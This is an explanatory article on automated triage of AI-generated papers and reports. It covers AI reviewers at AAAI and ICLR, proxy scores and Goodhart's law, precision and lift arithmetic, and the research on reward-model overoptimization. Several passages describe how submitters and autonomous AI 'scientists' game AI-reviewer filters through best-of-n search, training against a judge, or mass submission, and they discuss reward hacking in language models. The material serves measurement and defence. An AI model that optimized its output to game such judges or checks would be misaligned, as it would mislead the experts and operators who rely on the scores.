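# Automated triage of AI-generated submissions: how filters are gamed and how to keep them informative

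## What automated triage is and why submissions are optimized to pass it

Automated triage is the use of software to decide which submissions human experts read first, or read at all. Scientific conferences, journals, employers and companies that pay for reports of software bugs all receive more submissions than their experts can examine, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made papers, proofs, bug reports and designs much easier to produce. A triage filter is the automated step that scores or sorts these submissions. Submitters (people, people using AI, and AI agents working alone) want their work to get through, so they have a reason to tailor it to the filter. The more they do this, the less informative a good score is to the experts.

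The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld began receiving large numbers of AI-generated submissions early. It took submissions from anyone at any time and paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words (Willison, 2023), or $120 to $2,640 per story. Before October 2022 the magazine banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarized or machine-written work, according to Fast Company Middle East (2023). It banned 50 in December and just under 120 in January. In mid-February the editor, Neil Clarke, reported in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that spam leading to bans had reached 38 per cent of the month's submissions. On 20 February more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he closed the magazine to new work. By then he had counted 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

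Clarke found most of these stories easy to recognize, though he suspected a few had got past him. But somebody still had to look at each one. He decided against using software to detect machine-written text because the tools flagged some human writing, missed some machine writing, and cost more than he thought any short-fiction magazine could afford.

Research conferences now receive many more submissions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its 2026 conference (AAAI, 2026). Roughly 23,000 remained after checks for compliance with its rules, nearly twice as many as it had reviewed the year before, and the programme committee grew to over 28,000 people. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, rose by 68 per cent, from 11,603 for 2025 to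 19,525 for 2026, while the number of reviewers rose by 18 per cent (ICLR, 2026). Hiemstra (2026) put ICLR's submissions for 2027 at about 60,000 in an unconfirmed social-media post.

The pressure begins before peer review. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers ahead of publication, received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024 (The Insider, 2026). Between 150 and 300 volunteers moderate them, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), or roughly 135 to 270 manuscripts per volunteer that month.

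In explaining its 2027 submission policies, ICLR attributes much of the growth in submissions to a field that was gaining newcomers faster than experts before AI tools could do much research work. The tools then let people generate what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they cannot verify.

### A triage pipeline, step by step

Arrangements differ from place to place, but a full pipeline has six steps.

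1. A submitter uploads the work. Some venues also ask for a statement about how AI contributed to it.

2. Software checks for faults that have a fairly definite answer, such as excess length, a missing section or a reference to a work that does not exist. For its 2026 conference ICLR (2026), in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, describes a system that extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance over titles that authors had translated into English, so at least three people examined every flagged paper before ICLR rejected it.

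3. An AI reviewer assesses what is left. An AI reviewer is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions) that someone has prompted or trained to assess a submission and score it.

4. A cut-off turns the scores into a sorting. The operator can fix a score, so that everything above 4 out of 5 goes forward, or fix a number, so that the best 500 go forward. If scores rise across the board, a fixed score lets the queue grow, whereas a fixed number keeps the queue the same length and changes only which submissions are in it.

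5. Experts read the submissions in the queue.

6. An editor, committee or company makes the final decision to publish, fund, hire or repair.

Submissions dropped at the second or fourth step usually have no expert judgement on record, so the operator learns how the accepted submissions turned out but almost nothing about the rest.

The AI review system that AAAI built for its 2026 conference shows how elaborate the third step can be. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a model that examines each paper in five passes, on story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can run code to test the mathematics in the evaluations and correctness passes, and can search the literature in the significance pass. It then drafts a review, criticizes the draft and revises it. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under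 $1 a paper.

A simpler set-up can fail to filter submissions even before anyone tries to game it. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, along with the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the manuscripts and the other two accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. Verma set no target acceptance rate, and a stricter prompt might well have lowered these figures, but a venue that used "accept" from one of the four lenient models as its cut-off would have sent nearly every manuscript to its experts.

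### Filters that reject, rank or advise

The effect of a filter's output on a submission matters as much as how the filter computes it. A rejecting filter can remove a submission before any expert sees it. A ranking filter orders the submissions, and experts review them from the top. It formally rejects nothing, but any submission the experts don't have time to reach is effectively rejected.

An advisory filter only gives a person something more to consider. The AAAI system was advisory: its reviews carried no score or recommendation and accompanied at least two human reviews, and humans made all decisions, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). AAAI's account of reviewer assignment describes an early cut-off for papers with overwhelmingly negative feedback in the first of two phases, but people applied it. ICLR likewise used detectors of AI-written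 text "to triage" (ICLR, 2025) and relied on its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, to identify the poor work.

Submitters gain less from optimizing for a filter that only advises reviewers than for one that rejects submissions. In the AAAI survey, only 13.8 per cent of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6 per cent said it had not. These shares are rough because the respondents chose to take part, and reviewers may not notice when an AI review influences them.

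The boundary between advising and deciding is also less firm than the rules suggest. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on an experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning that assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy of limited use. Of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey, 22.5 per cent admitted to using a language model anyway. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. Still, a submission written for an AI reviewer may be read by one even at a venue that officially doesn't use them.

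Some researchers would give AI reviews a much larger role. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026) reports a study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI reviews with 134 human ones. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time. King and Worthington discuss, among other changes, having authors submit a dossier containing the paper, an AI review made with the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the editors' preference does not show how well AI reviews would hold up when authors tailor their papers to them. Authors could easily do this under the dossier scheme by running the official prompt and revising the paper until the review was favourable.

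### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

Experts want to know whether a submission is correct and whether it is significant. ICLR calls correctness mostly objective but sometimes hugely laborious to verify, and significance entirely subjective. A filter cannot settle either question with little effort, so it computes a proxy score, a number that stands in for the qualities experts care about. The score might be the overall mark from an AI reviewer, or a sum of marks for clarity, method and originality.

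The proxy is often weak to begin with. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 984 papers from a reviewing platform in computational linguistics. Scores from different human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.264, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The best pairing of AI model and prompt reached 0.385, but that figure is inflated because it compares the AI score with whichever human score was closest. Human scores are also a noisy measure of quality, so even a filter that matched them exactly would make many mistakes.

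A weak proxy can still be useful if nobody optimizes for it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in 1997, gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hatzel and colleagues apply the law to AI reviewers, arguing that once authors optimize their papers for the reviews, the reviews may stop reflecting the quality of the papers even if they did so at first.

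The process runs in a loop, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 papers arrive, 100 of them good, and the filter passes any paper that carefully discusses its own limitations. Careful authors tend to include such a discussion, so 80 of the good papers have one, compared with only 90 of the 900 poor ones. The experts receive 170 papers, of which 47 per cent are good, compared with 10 per cent of all submissions. The filter is useful, although it also rejects 20 good papers.

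Then submitters learn what gets through. They may read the guidelines, compare notes on rejections or ask a language model what reviewers like. The next year, 95 of the good papers have the discussion, and so do 450 of the poor ones, because a language model can write a passable one in seconds. Now 545 papers pass, and 17 per cent are good. If the experts still have time for only 170, chosen at random from those that passed, they will find about 30 good papers instead of the 80 they used to find. The filter's code hasn't changed, but writing a discussion of limitations no longer takes a careful author.

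To keep submitters from learning how to avoid detection, Clarke refused to publish the patterns by which he recognized machine-written stories. He also pointed out that one company sold both detection tools and a tool for getting past them. In an interview for Marketplace's *what happens when robots write sci fi*, he compared himself to people who run spam filters, who have to answer every new trick with one of their own.

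Submitters sometimes respond to automated triage in ways the operator wants. ICLR considers improving the work one of the purposes of peer review, and an author who runs a missing experiment because an AI review identified the gap improves both the paper and its score. The harm comes from changes that raise the score without improving the work.

### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is how hard people or programs search, edit or train to raise the proxy score. It comes from people editing with AI help, from developers who train generators against a judge or search their outputs for ones it scores highly, and from the volume of submissions.

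Editing with AI help is the most ordinary of these. A researcher gives a draft to a chatbot, asks what a reviewer would object to, and revises. Most people who do this probably just want a better paper. The detection company Pangram scanned ICLR 2026 papers and estimated that AI had written more than half the text in 9 per cent of them (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). Detectors make errors, and AI-written text is not necessarily aimed at a filter. Still, this kind of editing can raise scores. Hatzel and colleagues automated it and raised the AI reviewer's overall score for 36 per cent of their papers. A single author may stop after a few rounds, but many authors consult the same few models, so their revisions are likely to drift in the same direction.

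A program can revise a generated paper by producing many versions, having a judge score them, and keeping the winner. This is called best-of-n, where n is the number of versions. A developer can also train the generator on the judge's scores, so that later papers tend to have the features that the judge scores highly even when nobody runs a search. Biswas and colleagues note that autonomous "AI scientists" already write, critique and revise papers in repeated loops. Their builders need not be targeting a particular conference. But if the critic in the loop uses the same underlying model as a conference's AI reviewer, a paper may arrive already fitted to that filter, after far more rounds of revision than a person would have patience for.

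As the number of poor submissions grows, more of them pass the filter even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose a filter passes 80 of 100 good papers and, by chance, 2 per cent of the poor ones. With 900 poor papers, 18 pass and the queue is 82 per cent good. With 9,000 poor papers and the same 100 good ones, 180 poor papers pass and the good share falls to 31 per cent, although no submitter knows anything about the filter and its error rate has not changed. An individual can also improve their odds by submitting more papers. If someone sends in 20 different poor papers, each with a 2 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three.

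Human committees also reward repeated submission. Hatzel and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and the second accepted roughly 15 per cent of the papers the first had rejected.

Some evidence suggests that a minority of submitters produces much of the excess. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference, and about 40 per cent of this group came from authors who had submitted several such papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of the group without full review and accepted the rest at about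 half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors. It also found excellent papers in the group, so a filter that shut out unknown authors would lose good work.

Keeping the details of a filter secret, as Clarke did, can slow down submitters who edit their papers or train models to pass it, because they need to know or guess what it rewards. Secrecy doesn't help against those who submit many papers and rely on some getting through by luck, since they don't need to know how the filter works.

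## Deciding what the filter must tell the experts, and measuring it

An operator cannot tell whether gaming has damaged a filter without knowing how well it worked before. Measuring that starts with deciding what counts as a good submission. A company that pays for bug reports can call a report good if its engineers reproduce the fault. A conference has a harder choice, because it could count papers its committee accepts, papers without a serious error, or papers its experts are glad to have read. A filter may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an AI reviewer that catches false proofs will still pass a correct paper that interests nobody.

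Whichever definition the operator picks, the experts have limited time. The filter is informative if the submissions in their queue are better than the same number drawn at random.

### The queue in numbers

In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, the filter at first passed 80 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 poor ones. Five measures describe that starting point:

- The base rate is the share of good submissions among everything that arrives: 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent.
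- Sensitivity is the share of good submissions that pass: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.
- The false-pass rate is the share of poor submissions that pass: 90 of 900, or 10 per cent.
- Precision is the share of good submissions in the experts' queue: 80 of 170, or 47 per cent.
- Lift is precision divided by the base rate: 47 divided by 10, or 4.7. For every paper they read, the experts find 4.7 times as many good ones as they would by reading at random.

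Precision depends on the filter's sensitivity and false-pass rate at a given cut-off, and on the base rate of good work among the submissions. The odds of good to poor submissions in the queue equal the odds among all submissions, multiplied by sensitivity and divided by the false-pass rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the filter multiplies them by 80/10 = 8, so the odds in the queue are 8 to 9, which is a precision of 47 per cent, as before.

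Now suppose that gaming raises the false-pass rate to 40 per cent and that the number of poor submissions grows from 900 to 2,900. The odds that a submission is good start at 1 to 29, and the filter only doubles them. It passes 80 good submissions and 1,160 poor ones, so the queue holds 1,240, of which 6.5 per cent are good. If the experts still have time for 170 and pick them at random, they will find about 11 good ones instead of 80. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

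| | Submissions | Queue | Precision | Lift | Good ones among 170 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 170 | 47% | 4.7 | 80 |
| More poor submissions, no gaming | 3,000 | 370 | 22% | 6.5 | 37 |
| Gaming, no extra submissions | 1,000 | 440 | 18% | 1.8 | 31 |
| Both | 3,000 | 1,240 | 6.5% | 1.9 | 11 |

When only the number of poor submissions grows, lift rises from 4.7 to 6.5, even though the experts find fewer than half as many good papers. The share of good papers in a random sample falls even more, so the filter makes a bigger difference. An operator should therefore use lift to decide whether the filter is still worth running, and precision to see whether the experts are spending their time well. Even in the last row the filter is worth keeping, because 170 papers drawn at random from all 3,000 would include only about 6 good ones.

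Sensitivity stays at 80 per cent in every row, so an operator who checked only whether good papers were still getting through would notice nothing wrong. Checking only lift is no safer. In the first row, a filter that passed just ten papers, all of them good, would have the highest possible lift but would reject 90 good papers.

### AUC, correlation and average error

All of these measures except the base rate depend on where the operator sets the cut-off. Researchers who compare AI reviewers usually don't choose one and instead report measures that cover the whole range of scores.

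The most common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve" (some papers write AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen good submission scores higher than a randomly chosen poor one, with ties counting as half. A filter that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter has an AUC of 1. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, it makes studies easier to compare but cannot give the precision of a queue.

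AUC can give a rough idea of how many good papers a filter will put near the top if we assume that the scores of good and poor submissions follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the filter in the first row of the table has an AUC of about 0.93. A filter with an AUC of 0.71 would put about 39 good papers among its top 170, compared with 80 for the first filter and 17 for a random draw.

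Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't detect inflation, so an AI reviewer that gave every paper exactly three points more than the human reviewers did would correlate perfectly with them. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the AI and human scores, detects inflation, but an AI reviewer can sometimes lower its error by giving every paper a middling score.

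*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. Human reviewers gave a set of ICLR papers an average of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave them 6.8 and Llama and Qwen gave them 7.9. Human scores were 1.53 points higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones. GPT-5's were 0.87 points higher, and Llama and Qwen barely separated the two groups. GPT-5's gap was only about half the human one, but its scores were also only about half as spread out, so relative to that spread it separated the groups roughly as well as a human reviewer. GPT-5's higher average would therefore not matter to a venue that sent its 500 highest-scoring papers forward, whereas scores from Llama or Qwen would be almost useless for choosing them.

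### How closely AI reviewers track human judgement

The studies in this part scored papers as submitted, before anyone deliberately rewrote them to get better scores from an AI reviewer. The results give an operator a baseline for measuring later damage.

Hatzel and colleagues compared models' scores for papers with those of human reviewers, who score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for guessing 2.5 for every paper. Unlike a constant guess, though, that combination's scores would be of some use for sorting papers, since they had a correlation of 0.353 with the closest human score. These results overstate how well the models do, because the researchers picked the best of five prompts on the same papers they reported. Averaged over the prompts, every model had an error of at least 0.74,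 which is worse than the constant guess. No single prompt was best for every model.

The same study found that rerunning a model with the same prompt hardly changed its average error or correlation, but often changed the scores of individual papers. For the four models that the researchers ran three times, 40.5 per cent of papers did not get the same score in every run, and 22.1 per cent got scores more than half a point apart. A venue could therefore run such a filter twice, measure about the same overall accuracy, and send its experts a noticeably different set of papers each time.

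In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The correlation between AI and human scores was 0.15, about the same as between two human reviewers of the same paper (0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference). The two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, also found that an AI reviewer can agree with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5's agreement with human panels was 0.36 for ICLR papers and 0.26 for NeurIPS papers, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 among the humans.

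Baumann and colleagues tested how well review scores predict acceptance, using the 75,800 official reviews at ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled about a fifth of them as fully AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.710.

This comparison is partly circular because the decision-makers saw all of these reviews, so both sets of scores influenced the outcome they were then used to predict. The circularity probably favours the human scores. Most of the roughly four reviews per ICLR paper were human, so the human average usually carried more weight in the decision. It was also less noisy because it included more reviews. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.798 against 0.751.

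*Style over Substance?* (2026) avoids the circularity because it generated its own AI reviews of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, and the committee never saw those reviews. The best of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71. Two quite different methods gave almost the same figure, so 0.71 is a reasonable estimate for AI reviewers of that generation at that conference, though newer models may do better. An operator without their own measurements should still expect something closer to 39 good papers in 170 than to 80.

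### Human labels are noisy

All of these studies compare AI reviewers with humans who disagree with one another, which limits how high any filter can score. If each human score is the sum of a paper's quality and an error that other reviewers don't share, then the correlation between two reviewers, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. A filter that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of √r with a single reviewer. This limit is 0.42 at ICLR, where r was 0.18, and 0.51 for the papers that Hatzel and colleagues used, where r was 0.264.

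Averaging several reviewers' scores raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel out. With k reviewers, the ceiling is √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)), or 0.68 for four ICLR reviewers. So an operator collecting expert scores to test a filter should get several independent scores for each paper and compare the filter with their average.

The same reasoning applies to agreement between AI reviewers. Charles Spearman's correction estimates what a correlation would be without noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal correlations. For the ICLR sample this gives 0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.14), or about 0.57, and replacing 0.14 with the conference-wide human figure of 0.18 lowers it to about 0.5. The estimate is rough because the sample has only sixty papers, but if it is about right, much of what AI reviewers agree on has little to do with what human reviewers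 agree on. A high score from a second AI reviewer may only reflect a preference it shares with the first, and submitters who discover that preference could exploit it with both.

Noise can also make an AI reviewer look better than a human one. *Style over Substance?* held out one human reviewer per paper and compared that person's score and the AI's score with the average of the remaining reviewers' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to that average, with 0.882 against the held-out human's 0.835 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. This measure is mean absolute error, reversed so that higher is better, and it favours any reviewer whose scores stay near the middle. A human with strong opinions loses points even when those opinions are right.

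### Judging the filter by what it let through

Experts usually read only the submissions that passed, so an operator can compare filter scores with expert judgements only among submissions that scored well. Because those scores lie close together, their correlation with the judgements shrinks even if the filter works as well as before, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

The size of the effect depends on u, the spread (standard deviation) of filter scores among passed submissions divided by their spread among all submissions. If the correlation among all submissions is r, the correlation among those that passed is

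ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose r is 0.5 and the top 17 per cent pass. If the scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.45 and the correlation in the queue is only 0.25. The operator would conclude that the filter was half as good as it is.

Because the filter scored every submission, the operator knows u and can invert the formula. This correction works only if the relation between score and quality is the same above and below the cut-off. Gaming breaks this condition by bringing poor submissions with high scores into the queue. A low correlation in the queue could therefore come from range restriction, gaming, or both. To tell these causes apart, the operator also needs expert judgements on some rejected submissions. Precision doesn't need the correction because it only concerns submissions in the queue.

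Published studies have a related problem, because rejected papers are often not public. Hatzel and colleagues found that, averaged over prompts, five of the six models correlated better with human scores over all papers than among the accepted or the rejected papers alone. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer they built at the company Sakana AI. Its scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.59 for ICLR papers, 0.45 for NeurIPS and 0.43 for the International Conference on Machine Learning. ICLR publishes all of its rejected papers. The other two publish only those whose authors agree, and the researchers suspect that these tend to be the stronger ones. The conferences also differ in other ways, and one of the three older systems they tested had its lowest correlation at ICLR, so range restriction is probably only part of the explanation.

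AI reviewers also have more trouble telling fairly good papers apart. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) examined 100 rejected ICLR papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 chosen for talks, an honour for the best work. Scores from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 separated accepted from rejected papers, but none of the three models' scores reliably separated talks from posters. Human scores did, with medians of 4 for rejected papers, 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks, though here again the conference had used the human scores in making its decisions.

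This sample may also make the easier task look easier than it is. Talks were a third of the sample but only 1.6 per cent of the papers from which the researchers drew it. A filter at a real conference would process far fewer outstanding papers and far more borderline ones.

An operator can avoid both circularity and range restriction by running the filter silently for one round. The filter scores every submission, but the experts read as before, without seeing the scores. If that round contains 100 good and 900 poor submissions and the filter performs as in the first row of the table, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way on sensitivity and 2 on the false-pass rate. If the experts only have time to read a random 200, about 20 of them good, the margin on sensitivity grows to about 18 points, which is too wide to detect anything but a large change.

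### Firmer criteria than reviewers' scores

Researchers can avoid some of the noise in human scores by asking experts narrower questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. The reviews came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI reviewers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

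For each paper, the scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer. The best human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, 83.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often significant, and 60.0 per cent of all its criticisms fully met all three standards, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best human reviewers. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter test for the AI reviewers, though a short list also leaves less room for trivial points.

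Their results suggest that an AI reviewer is not always wrong when it disagrees with human reviewers. Two human reviewers of a paper raised the same criticism about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for two AI reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of those to be correct. An AI reviewer that marked a paper down for a real flaw that its human reviewers had missed would be counted as wrong in a study that judged it against their scores.

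Even this criterion is noisy. Where two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8 per cent of the time and on its significance 59.9 per cent. Since most criticisms were correct, two raters would often agree on correctness by chance. Two standard corrections for this give very different values, 0.28 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A bigger limitation for anyone running a filter is that the journals had published all 82 papers, so the study cannot give a false-pass rate. An AI reviewer might criticize good papers very well and still give poor ones a high score.

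Known errors are an even firmer criterion. Teo and colleagues used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers, one per copy. They graded each contradiction by how closely the altered passage related to the paper's main claims. With four reviews per paper, their system caught more than 70 per cent of the contradictions in the main claims, about four times as many as the next-best existing system, though part of that advantage came from using a newer model. It caught a smaller share of the less important contradictions.

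The system did much worse on real mistakes. The researchers also gave it papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of an error. It raised a similar concern in only 26 per cent of cases and identified the exact error in 16 per cent. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, because human raters found that about a third of them did not fit the surrounding sentences. The withdrawn papers also came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the developers designed the system for machine-learning papers.

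With a detection rate of 26 per cent, a filter that rejected papers only when it found such an error would let through about 74 per cent of the papers that had one. To work out precision or lift, the operator would also need to know how often the system reports a serious error in a sound paper. The detection rates do not include this, but a small user study gives some indication. When researchers tried the system on their own manuscripts and responded to individual comments, they agreed with only 68 per cent of the weaknesses it listed. Authors are not neutral about their own papers, so the true share of valid criticisms may be higher.

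## Estimating how much optimization a score can bear

The measures in the last section describe a filter before anyone optimizes for it. How quickly they worsen depends on how hard submitters search for a better score and on what they can change to get one. Much of what researchers know about this comes from training language models, where developers also optimize for a score that only approximates what they want and can push the optimization as far as they like.

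### Reward models and KL divergence

Developers want language models to give answers that people prefer, but nobody can judge every answer a model produces during training. They therefore collect a limited set of human judgements, usually by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that reads an answer and outputs a number. In the standard method, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

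1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

The prediction is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when one score is a point higher, and 88 per cent when it is two points higher. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

An AI reviewer does the same job as a reward model, even if its operator only prompted it and never trained it on human choices. Some language model developers use another AI model's judgements in place of human ones, and Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then inherits that model's blind spots.

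The developers next train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high rewards. To keep it from changing too much, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the starting model. This divergence is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all possible answers, where P is an answer's probability after training and Q is its probability before.

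Suppose a model used to end one answer in ten with a summary and now ends half of them that way. If nothing else about its answers has changed, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats, using natural logarithms. The divergence is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model favours answers that used to be rare.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a policy before its answers get worse. Using human judges would have taken a very large number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the comparisons. They then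 optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimized against the proxy in two ways. They used best-of-n, with the proxy score picking out the best answer, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy step by step so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization means optimizing past the point where a higher proxy score goes with better answers.

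One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top score was 0.90, for a sentence about a tornado and sharp debris that the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole. The gold model scored it slightly above the sponge, so the gold model was itself only a rough substitute for human judgement. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only on average over many questions.

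To describe the average curves, Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score is then

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers estimate a and b from data, separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how much the answers improve at first, and b describes how quickly the improvement wears off.

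Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (One of the paper's figures mislabels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score; it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak divergence. For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement-learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small amounts of training.

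For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. If candidates never tie, the winner's percentile u among all possible answers has density n uⁿ⁻¹, whereas a random answer's percentile has density 1. The divergence between the two is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which works out at

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The table gives this divergence for several values of n. The last column shows the gain in gold score for an invented proxy with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

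| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For this proxy, most of the improvement comes from the first ten candidates. The peak is at about 147 candidates, followed by a slow decline. A test that stopped at 100 candidates would show only improvement.

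Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies, and those trained on more data, reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

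KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods of optimization. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, so an operator comparing ways of gaming a filter should start with how much each one raises the filter's score.

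The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve had half the error of a quadratic curve when fitted to how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The study also corrected the training for answer length, since longer answers are an easy way to win approval. The correction did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

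### What more training data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak moves as the proxy gets more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove one for a simplified model. The quality of each possible response is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses suits any given prompt. The developer has M pairwise comparisons and lets the policy diverge by at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality. The average gain in quality then cannot exceed

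σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one outside the comparisons gives average quality. At best, the developer picks the best suitable response among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. This limit holds however the developer fits the proxy. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a proxy that achieve a fixed fraction of nearly the same limit. They conclude that the divergence budget K should grow roughly like the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

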